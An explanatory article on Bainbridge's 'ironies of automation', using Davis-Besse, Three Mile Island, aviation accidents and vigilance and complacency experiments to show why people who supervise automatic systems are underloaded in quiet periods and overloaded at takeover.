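# The paradox of automation: why people who supervise machines are idle one moment and overloaded the next

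## What the paradox says, and the terms it needs

The paradox of automation is that automating most of a task can make the part left to people harder. While things go well, the person supervising an automatic system has little to do. When something goes wrong, that person has to work out what has happened and fix it, often within minutes, in a task they no longer perform themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the argument its classic form in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was thinking mainly of chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, and researchers have since applied her reasoning to ships, trains, cars and software.

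### A night shift at Davis-Besse

On 9 June 1985 the midnight crew took over the control room of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater* (2008), a training chapter based on interviews with the crew, describes an easy handover. No tests were under way, no changes were planned, and the reactor was running at 90 per cent power. Nearly every major control was in automatic. The exception was one of the two main feedwater pumps, which the staff were running by hand as a precaution because both pumps had had control problems since April. These pumps supply water to the steam generators, where it boils and carries heat away from the reactor. For an hour the operators looked over the panels and checked instruments. At 1:35 a.m. one of the two reactor operators was having a snack in the kitchen, and the other was studying for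 an exam at a desk.

Then the other pump stopped. The assistant shift supervisor, just back from a break, saw the flow reading drop, and people in nearby rooms heard the pump's turbine winding down. Thirty seconds later the reactor shut down automatically. Within seconds the main steam valves closed when they should have stayed open, cutting off the steam that drove the remaining pump. Steam generators of this type can boil dry in as little as five minutes.

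At 1:41 an operator went to start the emergency water supply just before the automatic system would have. He had to pick from five identical sets of buttons, at knee height on a back panel, and he pressed the wrong two. This cut off emergency water to both steam generators. The shift supervisor corrected the mistake about a minute later, but two valves failed to reopen and both emergency pumps had already tripped.

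By 1:44 the crew had run out of things to try from the control room. Operators ran to locked compartments deep in the plant to open valves and reset pumps by hand. The assistant shift supervisor got a spare pump ready in about four minutes, a job that had taken colleagues 15 to 20 minutes in a walk-through. Water was flowing again between 1:51 and 1:55. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) records no abnormal release of radioactivity and no major damage.

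It is hard to say whether the quiet hour made the next twenty minutes worse. By 1:41 the operator who pressed the wrong buttons had been working hard for six minutes, and the layout of the panel explains his mistake well enough. The outcome of such an emergency depends on what people were doing beforehand, what signalled the trouble, how much time they had, and what they could still do. At Davis-Besse the signals were clear and the crew had very little time, but they could still leave the room and turn a valve with a wrench.

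### The supervisor's job

The crew were doing *supervisory control*, which means setting goals for an automatic system, watching it and stepping in when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides the job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. In a quiet hour, the supervisor does almost nothing but monitor. The supervisor has to diagnose and intervene at the same time during a *takeover*, the moment when a person must resume a task or decision that the machine was handling, as when a pilot takes the controls after an autopilot disconnects.

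How much the person has to resume depends on the *degree of automation*, which is how much of a task the machine performs, from sensing to deciding to acting. A detector that only sounds an alarm when a pipe leaks has a low degree of automation, while a system that also picks the right valve and closes it has a high one.

*Mental workload* is the share of a person's limited attention and processing capacity that a task uses. Young, in *Human Performance in the Spotlight*, describes it as a balance between the task's demands and the resources a person brings to it, such as skill and experience. An air traffic controller with ten years in a sector may find a dozen aircraft routine, while a trainee can barely keep up with them. *Overload* occurs when demand is greater than a person can meet in the time available, which was roughly the Davis-Besse crew's situation between 1:41 and 1:44.

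*Underload* is demand so low that attention and performance fall. Mark Young, an inspector at the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, gives two London Underground examples in *Automation and mental workload*, written for the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA). An automatic system drove both trains between stations, while the operators worked the doors and started the trains. At Notting Hill Gate in January 2018, an operator started the train with a passenger caught in the doors, and it dragged her about 15 metres into the tunnel. Investigators thought the repetitive, undemanding routine had probably left him acting without consciously taking in what was in front of him. That September, at Finchley Road, a door fault interrupted a similar stretch of easy work. The operator bypassed the safety interlock, and the train ran for 56 seconds with ten doorways open, though nobody fell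 out.

These are investigators' reconstructions of a person's mental state, so they can't be much stronger than "likely." Air traffic control provides some supporting evidence. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) notes reports of operational errors at low workload as well as high, and cites a suggestion that heavy research on overload had led people to neglect low workload.

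### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge begins with designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient and therefore try to remove them. But designers make errors too, and those errors can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also never quite succeed in removing operators, because they automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The remaining tasks can be an arbitrary collection, since nobody designed them as a job for a person. In practice, she writes, operators have to watch that the automatic system works properly and, when it does not, take over or call someone more experienced.

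Taking over from a machine requires practised skill. Bainbridge cites studies of operators who had to move a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made very few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to its new value, while with inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, especially the sense of how much to correct and when, so a former expert who has spent a long time watching may perform like a beginner. They have to wait for the result of each action, cannot easily tell a fault in the plant from their own misjudgement, and must then make further corrections, which add to the workload. This happens when something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

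Barry Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a later tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, describes an accident at sea that closely matches her prediction. The two senior officers of a cruise ship had entered unsuitable settings in its automatic navigation system, handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. When the ship began to turn too sharply, the mate switched to manual steering, as his training would suggest, and steered into wider and wider swings until the ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. This is an example of the *out-of-the-loop problem*, in which people who have been monitoring a task rather than doing it take over more slowly or less effectively. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of oscillation, though the accident had less to do with rusty steering than with the mate not knowing what settings he had inherited.

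Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they forget what they are taught in a classroom unless they also practice it. Bainbridge mentions a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience.

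An operator with general knowledge of the plant still needs to know its current state. Bainbridge points out that operators hold this in their heads as predictions and half-made decisions about what to do next, rather than as a list of raw readings. These take time to build. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency has no time to do this and has to act on minimal information.

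Those who arrived early were seeking what was later called *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The operator at Davis-Besse had it at 1:41. He could see the water levels falling, knew that no feedwater was coming and expected the emergency system to start itself shortly, but he still pressed the wrong buttons.

Bainbridge thinks the operator's job is impossible even if it only involves watching and calling for help. Citing laboratory work from 1950, she holds that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Psychologists use the term *vigilance decrement* for the way people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch. For example, a guard who spots every flicker on a screen at nine o'clock may miss one at ten. So an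 alarm has to detect the signals, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Calling a supervisor does not help much either if the supervisor is also out of practice. According to Strauch, when an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, operators and the supervisors they called in misread the alarms for over 17 hours, and at times ran the pumps, which pushed more oil out of the break.

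People monitor automation less well after it has worked reliably for a long time. *Complacency* means checking an automatic system less than its real risk of failure warrants. In 1984, the crew of a DC-10 landing in New York relied on an automatic throttle to control their speed, although it had a record of recent malfunctions. The plane touched down about 30 knots faster than the speed they had selected and ran off the runway.

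Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Bainbridge warned that a controller which corrects for a drift will keep the readings near normal until the problem is beyond control. Two years later, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet, after what the National Transportation Safety Board called an uneventful flight from Taipei. The uneven thrust pushed the nose to one side. In Strauch's account, the autopilot held the course with larger and larger inputs until it could correct no further, and the aircraft went into a steep, spiralling dive. The crew recovered and landed at San Francisco.

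Bainbridge's argument about checking the machine's decisions is the part of her paper that has held up best. A company installs a computer because it can decide faster than a person, weighing more factors by more exact criteria, so no person can check in real time whether it is applying its rules correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company automated because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds the supervisor is supposed to overrule the machine. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concludes. This poses a difficulty for *meaningful human control*, the requirement in law and policy that people have real, informed influence over what an autonomous system does, beyond a nominal right to intervene.

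People in that position may defer to the machine. *Automation bias* is trusting a machine's advice or silence despite evidence against it, as when an operator sees a tank level falling and does nothing because no alarm has sounded. Writers do not always distinguish it from complacency. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), for example, defines automation bias as blind reliance without active monitoring, which covers much of both. The useful difference is that an operator showing automation bias has seen the evidence and still believed the machine, while a complacent operator has not looked.

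Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators are almost never needed and so get no practice. Frequent alarms would give them constant practice at controlling the plant and thinking about it. She knew of one plant where managers had to stay through the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She tells the story to show how much skill matters to people, but switching to manual also gave those operators practice they didn't get when the process ran automatically.

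Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" opens by defining irony and paradox. An irony is a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect. A paradox is a statement that seems absurd but may be well founded. The ironies are the individual ways automation backfires. For example, designers try to remove the operator to prevent errors, but leave the operator with the hardest tasks. The paradox that sums up these ironies is that automation gives the operator a job that only someone already controlling the process could do.

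### Four claims in one argument

Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own for this paper. She assembled other people's findings into a chain of reasoning, and the chain contains four claims that could be true or false separately:

- Quiet periods weaken attention. On Bainbridge's reading this takes about half an hour, and a rest or a fresh pair of eyes ought to undo it.
- People lose awareness of the situation. A well-rested expert who walks into the control room in mid-crisis has this problem and none of the others.
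- Skill fades. That takes months or years, and no improvement to the display will bring it back.
- Work arrives in a burst at takeover. Even someone alert, informed and in practice can have more to do than the minutes allow.

Davis-Besse is good evidence for the burst of work but weak evidence for the other claims. The cruise ship is mostly a case of lost awareness. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one problem may not help with another, just as more frequent breaks will not improve a person's steering skills.

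Automation can cut a person's average workload and raise the peak at the same time. Suppose an eight-hour shift includes one fault that needs half an hour of work, and workload is measured as a percentage of what the operator can handle. In this made-up example, running the plant by hand takes 40 per cent of capacity for seven and a half hours, and the fault takes 90 per cent, so the average is about 43. If the routine work is automated, watching takes only 10 per cent, but the fault takes 130, because in the same half hour the operator must also find out what state the plant is in, work out what the automatic system was doing, and correct mistakes they make from lack of practice. The average drops to 17.5, and a manager looking at that number would think the job had become much easier, even though the peak is now more than the operator can handle.

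The overload may be even worse. Young explains underload by saying that attention degrades when demand stays very low, so the person meets the emergency with less capacity than usual. If capacity shrank by a fifth, the 130 per cent would become more than 160 per cent.

Automation does not always raise the peak workload, though. Bainbridge cites experiments in which people performed better by hand when they had only one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulation. In another study, pilots reported planning more deeply during aircraft emergencies with the autopilot on, presumably because it left them free to think. Automation that keeps working through an emergency reduces the workload, but it can add to it if it stops working or needs supervising at the busiest moment. Young's article uses the term "clumsy automation" for systems that make the easy parts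 of a job easier and the hard parts harder.

The time available to respond matters as much as the effort required. Bainbridge thinks a person cannot be the safeguard against failures that unfold within seconds. The response has to be automatic and reliable, and if engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. When the response can wait several minutes, a person has some chance of working out what is happening.

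For a long time, hardly anyone tested the burst directly. The National Research Council's *Workload Transition* (1993) examined abrupt jumps in demand, mainly in tank crews. Its chapter *Recommendations for Research* reports many case histories of serious and sometimes dangerous drops in performance after a sudden shift from low to high workload, but little research on the shift itself. Such case histories tend to overrepresent failures, because investigators seldom study crews that cope.

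### Still unresolved, and a complaint about the field

Strauch, who spent his career at the National Transportation Safety Board and took part in several of the investigations he describes, judged in 2017 that the ironies remained unresolved, and he did not expect that to change soon. No developer can promise a system free of faults, so regulators and the public will keep wanting a person in reserve, and that role creates the problem. His strongest evidence is that crews repeated a mistake made in the 1984 landing in New York. Crews approaching Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013 also failed to watch their airspeed, which they believed the automatic throttle was holding, and both aircraft crashed. The mistake recurred even though the aviation industry studies its accidents unusually closely and circulates the reports worldwide. The airline in the 2013 crash discouraged its pilots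 from flying by hand even occasionally, although Bainbridge had recommended this thirty years earlier.

Strauch also reports that flying had become much safer. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. When he wrote, the country's last fatal jet airliner accident was the one in San Francisco four years earlier. He credits better equipment, procedures, training and oversight, including automatic warnings of terrain and other aircraft. So the ironies can persist even when automation does more good than harm overall. Bainbridge's argument predicts the kind of accident that remains, and the record since 1983 has mostly supported that prediction.

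Recent writers find the same pattern in work with artificial intelligence. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes office workers who have moved from writing text to checking a model's text. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that experts rely too much on AI just outside their speciality, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker (2024) make a different sort of criticism in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They object that human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines and to which Bainbridge's paper belongs, has treated people as faulty machine parts since it began around 1950. On that view, variation in how people work is a defect, and training, procedures, design and automation are ways to suppress it. Hollnagel and Dekker reply that plans never quite fit the work as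 people actually do it, and that human variation fills the gap. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams had to reconfigure a new monitoring display before every heart operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that few of the field's own remedies would work without such adjustments.

Bainbridge would probably agree with much of this, since she too blames designers who see the operator only as a source of error. But the criticism changes how one reads an accident. At Davis-Besse, human variability led operators to press the wrong buttons, but also to get a spare pump ready in a quarter of the expected time. Tighter rules meant to prevent the error might well have prevented the fast work on the pump too. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that variation has to stay within acceptable limits, but they offer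 no way to tell beforehand whether a departure from the plan will rescue a plant or endanger it, and an operator with five minutes left has to make that judgement on the spot.

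## Experiments on people who watch a reliable machine

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching comes from research that began during the Second World War. British aircrew on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay searched their radar screens for German U-boats, and the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the National Research Council's *Workload Transition*, points out that the crews were well trained and had every reason to try hard. According to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), the psychologist Norman Mackworth took on a commission in 1943 to find out why they missed so much. He studied the problem in a laboratory, and later researchers added a machine for people to watch. Their experiments test Bainbridge's claims about attention and lost awareness separately from everything else that happens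 in a control room.

### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's device looked like a clock without numbers. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and the participant had to report each double jump. Nir Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 in 20 minutes, or one movement in a hundred. At that rate, a two-hour watch included 72 double jumps.

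Shalev describes a drastic fall in detection after the first half hour, with performance staying low for the rest of the watch. The National Research Council's chapter gives a milder account, in which accuracy dropped by about 10 per cent in the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly. In later experiments with many other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. People also get slower, as in an early experiment described in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), where response times rose over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes.

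Mackworth also tried changing the conditions of the watch. A 30-minute break after the first half hour restored performance completely. Another group watched for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when it came after an hour. The message only encouraged them to try harder. A third group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned them to expect more signals then, but the warning made no difference. So people who were doing badly after an hour could still do much better without rest, but knowing that the next stretch mattered was not enough.

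A missed signal can mean that the watcher could not tell it from the background, or that they half saw it and decided not to report it. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) objects that vigilance researchers still rely largely on single measures such as the detection rate, which cannot separate the two. Signal detection theory can, because it also counts false alarms. If H is the share of real signals a person reports and F is the share of ordinary events they report by mistake, their sensitivity is

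d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Their response criterion, β, measures how much evidence they want before they report anything. In the standard version of the theory, ln β = [z(F)² − z(H)²] / 2.

Suppose a watcher starts by reporting 84 per cent of the signals, with false alarms on 16 per cent of the other events. An hour later the figures are 69 and 7 per cent. Detection has dropped by 15 points, but sensitivity (d′) is still about 2, while the response criterion (β) has risen from 1 to about 2.6. The watcher can tell signals from other events as well as before, but now needs stronger evidence before reporting one. If the false alarms had stayed at 16 per cent, sensitivity would have fallen to 1.5.

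Many studies find that watchers become less willing to report signals, according to the National Research Council's chapter, perhaps because they learn during the session how rare the signals are. Their sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, with faint signals, fast-moving events or something to hold in memory. The vigilance decrement is therefore less of a biological limit than Bainbridge's half-hour figure suggests. A manager can make watchers more willing to report, for example by not punishing false alarms. But watchers who are rightly reluctant to report, because nearly every suspicious flicker has turned out to be nothing, will still miss some real signals.

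### A machine that catches most of the faults

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a simple flight simulation on a PC. The participants kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand. Unlike Mackworth's participants, they had an automatic routine to watch the gauges for faults as they worked, but they had to catch any fault it missed.

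*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report by the same group, describes the design in detail for 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Four gauges represented temperature and pressure, and their pointers normally fluctuated around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of the pointers shifted off centre. The automation usually detected this, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. The experimenters had told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. They had also told participants to focus on the other two tasks.

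One group had automation with constant reliability. For half of these people it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten minutes (87.5 per cent), and for the other half it caught 9 (56.25 per cent). For another group, the reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone did four half-hour sessions, and the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the final one. In the 100 minutes before that, each person with varying automation had to catch 45 faults that the automation missed. Each person with constant automation had to catch either 20 or 70, an average of 45, so the two groups had equal practice overall.

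People had detected over 70 per cent of the faults when they did the gauge task by hand. Their detection rate soon passed 80 per cent with varying automation and stayed above it after the fourth ten-minute block, but it remained low with constant automation. The difference was significant in all 12 blocks except the first. The constant group improved when the automation shut down but never caught up. Both groups did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the varying group's better detection did not come at the expense of its other tasks.

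The researchers had predicted the gap between the two groups from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms an early view of a device and keeps it as long as the device behaves the same way. They were surprised that the level of reliability made no difference within the constant group, since one might expect a machine that misses nearly half the faults to keep people alert. They concluded that the varying group's better performance was not simply a result of unreliable automation giving it more faults to catch. But with 24 people divided among the conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability.

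When the 1993 participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the reliability varied. So the faults were easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other work to do and the automation appeared to be handling the gauges. Consistent with this, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, cite several eye-tracking studies in which operators looked at the raw information less often with automation than under manual control.

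Parasuraman and colleagues call this complacency, as do most later writers. The word may be a little unfair to the participants, who had been told to concentrate on the other two tasks and did so. Calling them complacent requires knowing how often they should have checked, which can't be determined from detection rates alone. But the finding does show how people can divide their effort sensibly and still leave the gauges unwatched. The participants also differed from the idle supervisor usually described, because they were busy the whole time.

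### After the aid fails

After noticing that a machine has failed, the person taking over must decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this decision in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Their participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem as a specialist might. Participants had different amounts of control in different conditions, and at some point the program failed.

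People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and how much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from active to passive processing. Someone who chooses a route has to compare it with the alternatives, and so already knows most of what they need when the program stops, whereas someone watching the program choose can accept a good answer without learning why it was good. This explanation is close to Bainbridge's point that operators hold the state of a plant in their heads as predictions and half-made decisions. It is less clear that low awareness caused the delay, because a person who had stopped paying attention would show both.

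Gouraud and colleagues cite Wickens and Kessel, who found that people removed from control of a system responded more slowly and less accurately, and Endsley and Rodgers, who found that air traffic controllers were poor at detecting conflicts in recorded traffic they could only watch. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), participants flew a simulated aircraft, tracking and monitoring by hand while a computer helped with targeting. The computer found the target, identified it and released the weapon under full automation, but left the final decision to release to the person under partial automation. Participants responded faster on the separate monitoring task when they made that decision themselves.

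Results like these gave designers a reason to look for levels of automation between manual and fully automatic. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared a range of levels in a dynamic control task. Later meta-analyses have examined how far the benefit of intermediate levels holds across studies.

A contrary result comes from another experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, on adaptive automation, in which control passes back and forth between person and machine. Eighteen young adults did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one of them automated for the next ten, and then took it back. They did this four times, while six others had no automation. The participants did not watch the automated task very closely, and reported between 25 and 50 per cent of the small deviations that the experimenters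 had planted in it. Yet they were no worse when they resumed manual control. Ten minutes may be too short to lose much. The tasks probably matter too, because a person who takes back a joystick can see almost everything they need to know on the screen, while someone who takes over a half-finished plan cannot.

### Why people watch badly

Psychologists disagree about why attention fails in these tasks. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argue that watching is hard, stressful work that uses up attention faster than the watcher can restore it. If so, people should get worse sooner when the task is more demanding, and rest should help. There is good evidence for both. After a break, Mackworth's subjects returned to their starting level. The National Research Council's chapter reviews research in which performance declines faster when ordinary events come more often, even though these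 events require no response. Performance also suffers when events come at irregular intervals, so the watcher can never safely look away. In one experiment with three displays to monitor at once, people got worse from the first signal.

But some harder tasks show hardly any decrement. In experiments by Adams and his associates, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, and their performance barely declined, although they missed many signals throughout. Warm and his collaborators later found similar results when they made a task more mentally demanding. The exhaustion account also has difficulty explaining the effect of Mackworth's telephone call. Its defenders can reply that the participants had some attention in reserve and the call prompted them to use it, but then performance had declined earlier at least partly because participants were less willing to use that reserve.

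Mark Young and Neville Stanton start from the opposite problem, underload. They propose that attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little. If so, a moderate amount of extra work should improve monitoring. Adams's results fit this quite well, as does a finding by Loeb and his co-workers that extra mental demand helps only up to a fairly low level, beyond which performance gets worse and the decrement returns.

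The gauge results are the main difficulty for Young and Stanton. Watching the gauges alone was surely less demanding than watching them while steering and managing fuel, so capacity should have been at its smallest, yet people caught the failures very efficiently. Perhaps a reduced capacity was still plenty for four gauges. That reply is reasonable, but it means that monitoring performance alone can't show whether capacity has shrunk. A better test would give people a sudden extra load after a quiet period and measure how much of it they could handle.

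Gouraud and colleagues suggest that the watcher's mind wanders to things unrelated to the task. In the studies they review, people's minds wander between 24 and 60 per cent of the time. If mind wandering explains poor monitoring, lapses should be most common in easy, familiar and monotonous work, and should end when something catches the person's attention, as the telephone call did.

The best evidence comes from pilots. Casner and Schooler had them fly approaches in a simulator and asked them at set moments what they were thinking about. At higher levels of automation, when the pilots were not interacting with the system, they were more likely to be thinking about unrelated matters than planning the rest of the flight. Gouraud and colleagues argue that theories of exhausted attention do not explain this. They also describe how small lapses can grow. A person who misses a detail understands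 the situation less well, so the display means less to them and holds their attention less, and they miss more.

Mind wandering does not explain everything either. The people who missed gauge faults in Parasuraman's simulation were attending to a joystick and several fuel pumps, and they kept up their performance on both. Gouraud and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people's minds wander because they trust the machine, or whether people come to trust it after their minds have wandered. In the title of an experiment they published in 2018, they reported that mind wandering was independent of how reliable the automation was, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a dependable machine frees the mind to wander.

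None of these explanations covers all the results. The gauge experiment makes more sense if people move their attention to wherever it seems to be needed. A second task will then draw their attention away from a reliable machine, and without a second task, their own thoughts may do so. Exhaustion would still matter where the signals are faint and the watcher gets no rest.

### Disengagement and loss of vigilance

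People may respond late because their attention has lapsed for a minute or because they have grown drowsy over an hour. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate these two causes by varying the length of each wait independently of the time spent on the task.

Twelve volunteers with an average age of 28 watched a simplified aircraft display showing altitude, speed, heading and flap position. The values drifted slightly all the time, and occasionally the autopilot made a larger change to one of them that lasted three seconds. Participants had to judge whether each large change went in the same direction, up or down, as the previous one, and press one key to accept the autopilot's action or another to reject it. This rule has no meaning in real flying, but people who answer approval prompts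 from a coding agent also accept or reject a machine's decisions one by one. The autopilot made 154 large changes in about 90 minutes, with a short break in the middle.

The waits between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds, and short waits were much more common. The researchers chose this mix to keep the chance of a change in the next moment about the same however long a participant had already waited. People usually respond faster after a long wait because they become surer that the signal is coming, and this effect could have hidden any slowing.

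Participants responded more slowly after longer waits. The estimated difference between the shortest and the longest wait is about a quarter of a second, assuming the response times in the statistical model are in seconds. Participants judged the change correctly about 90 per cent of the time, and the length of the wait had no clear effect on their accuracy. They did not get slower as the session went on, and if anything they sped up a little.

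The researchers looked at eye movements in the four seconds before each change, when the screen showed only the background drift. After longer waits, people made fewer rapid eye movements and looked at fewer places, each for longer. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and each look became shorter. These opposite changes in the length of a look are the best reason to think that two different things were happening. People's eyelids also drooped slightly over the session, but that result became uncertain when the researchers allowed for differences between individuals.

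The separation is convincing as a pattern in the eyes, but it is less clear that the slow change was a loss of vigilance. Ficarella and colleagues doubt that it was boredom or fatigue, because either should have made people slower over time, but so should a loss of vigilance. The break may have helped, as they suggest, or people may have got better at an odd task just as their alertness fell. The researchers also excluded every change to which a participant gave no answer, about 10 per cent of the total. Those may well include the changes that people failed to notice, which Mackworth counted as failures.

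The researchers then used each person's eye movements to predict whether the next response would be fast or slow. The best predictions were 56 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Eye movements therefore carry some information about readiness, but a warning system with this accuracy would be wrong 44 per cent of the time.

### Volunteers and professionals

The machines in these experiments fail far more often than real ones. Even the more reliable automation in Parasuraman's simulation missed 12 faults an hour, while Gouraud and colleagues describe operators whose systems fail once in ten million hours. A pilot may never see a particular failure in a whole career, and a half-hour session cannot recreate how that affects a person's expectations.

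Researchers make failures common for a practical reason. Each failure gives them one measurement, so if each participant met only one, they would need a great many participants. In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022) had 18 people supervise a simulated aircraft as it steered around obstacles. They made the aircraft choose wrongly 40 per cent of the time to get enough brain recordings to analyse, and froze the simulation after each choice until the participant had judged it. This is a reasonable way to study how the brain registers a machine's error, but it can't show how well someone would catch an unexpected error while the aircraft kept moving.

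People probably detect failures better in experiments, where failures are frequent, than they would at work. In the vigilance studies reviewed in the National Research Council's chapter, people detect more signals when signals are common, and those who train with common signals continue to do better when signals become rare. Parasuraman and colleagues expected complacency to be a problem also at reliabilities of 99 per cent and above. However, they did not test this directly, and the two constant reliability levels they compared gave similar results.

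Other differences could favour the professionals. They know when trouble is more likely, they have alarms and colleagues, and a mistake could kill them. Most laboratory volunteers have had only a few minutes of practice on a task they will never do again. Still, the wartime radar operators missed submarines despite their training and the danger, and the controllers and pilots in the later studies also did worse when they only watched. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents reported to NASA in which people seemed to have relied too much on automation. Of these, 77 per cent probably involved a failure of vigilance, although this was judged afterwards from written reports.

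These experiments provide much less evidence on the rest of Bainbridge's argument. A volunteer with ten minutes' training has no expert skill to lose, so they cannot show how fast such skill fades. In most of them, the emergency also ends with a key press. For example, a participant who spots a drifting gauge presses a button and the pointer returns to the centre. A control-room operator has to find out why the gauge is drifting, often while other alarms are going off, and may make things worse by acting on the wrong diagnosis.

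## Control rooms: Three Mile Island and the Milford Haven refinery

Alarms are the usual remedy for the poor vigilance that Mackworth and his successors found. But a large plant has hundreds of alarms, and a single fault can set off many of them at once. The operator then has to work out the cause from more signals than anyone could read.

### Three Mile Island

At 4:00:36 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was running at 97 per cent power. Edward Frederick and Craig Faust were in the control room. Their shift supervisor, William Zewe, was in a glass office behind them, and the foreman was out in the plant, where his crew was clearing a blocked pipe.

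The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, as they would at Davis-Besse six years later. Within two seconds the safety system had shut down the turbine. The reactor's own cooling water heated and expanded, and the rising pressure opened a relief valve on top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the pressure. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut down automatically. Emergency feedwater pumps also started.

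The relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open. Its light on the panel showed only whether the electric power that opened the valve was on, not the valve's position. The power had gone off, so the operators assumed that the valve had shut. Cooling water drained out through it for the next 2 hours and 22 minutes.

By then alarms were going off across the panel. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, counts more than 100 in the first few minutes, with no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. Over five minutes, that would average at least one alarm every three seconds. Faust told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

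Two minutes into the accident, the pressure had dropped so far that two large emergency pumps started automatically and sent about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the cooling system. This was the right response to a leak. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators took a high level to mean the whole system had plenty of water. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because pressure is then hard to control and the system may be damaged. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, Frederick shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than a tenth of the original total.

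The level gauge was accurate, but it no longer showed how much water was in the reactor. At first the level rose because the operators had turned on a pump that added water faster than the valve let it out. From about five and a half minutes into the accident, steam bubbles formed in the cooling system and pushed water up into the pressurizer. Falling pressure at a steady temperature was a sign of a leak, and the panel displayed both readings. But as the Commission points out, nothing on the panel showed directly that this combination meant the water was turning to steam. The operators would have had to work that out while the alarms were still sounding.

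The crew also had to deal with a second fault. The emergency feedwater pumps were running, but a closed valve on each line kept the water from reaching the steam generators. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. Faust found the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them. The delay made no significant difference to the outcome, but it added to the confusion as the crew tried to understand the larger problem.

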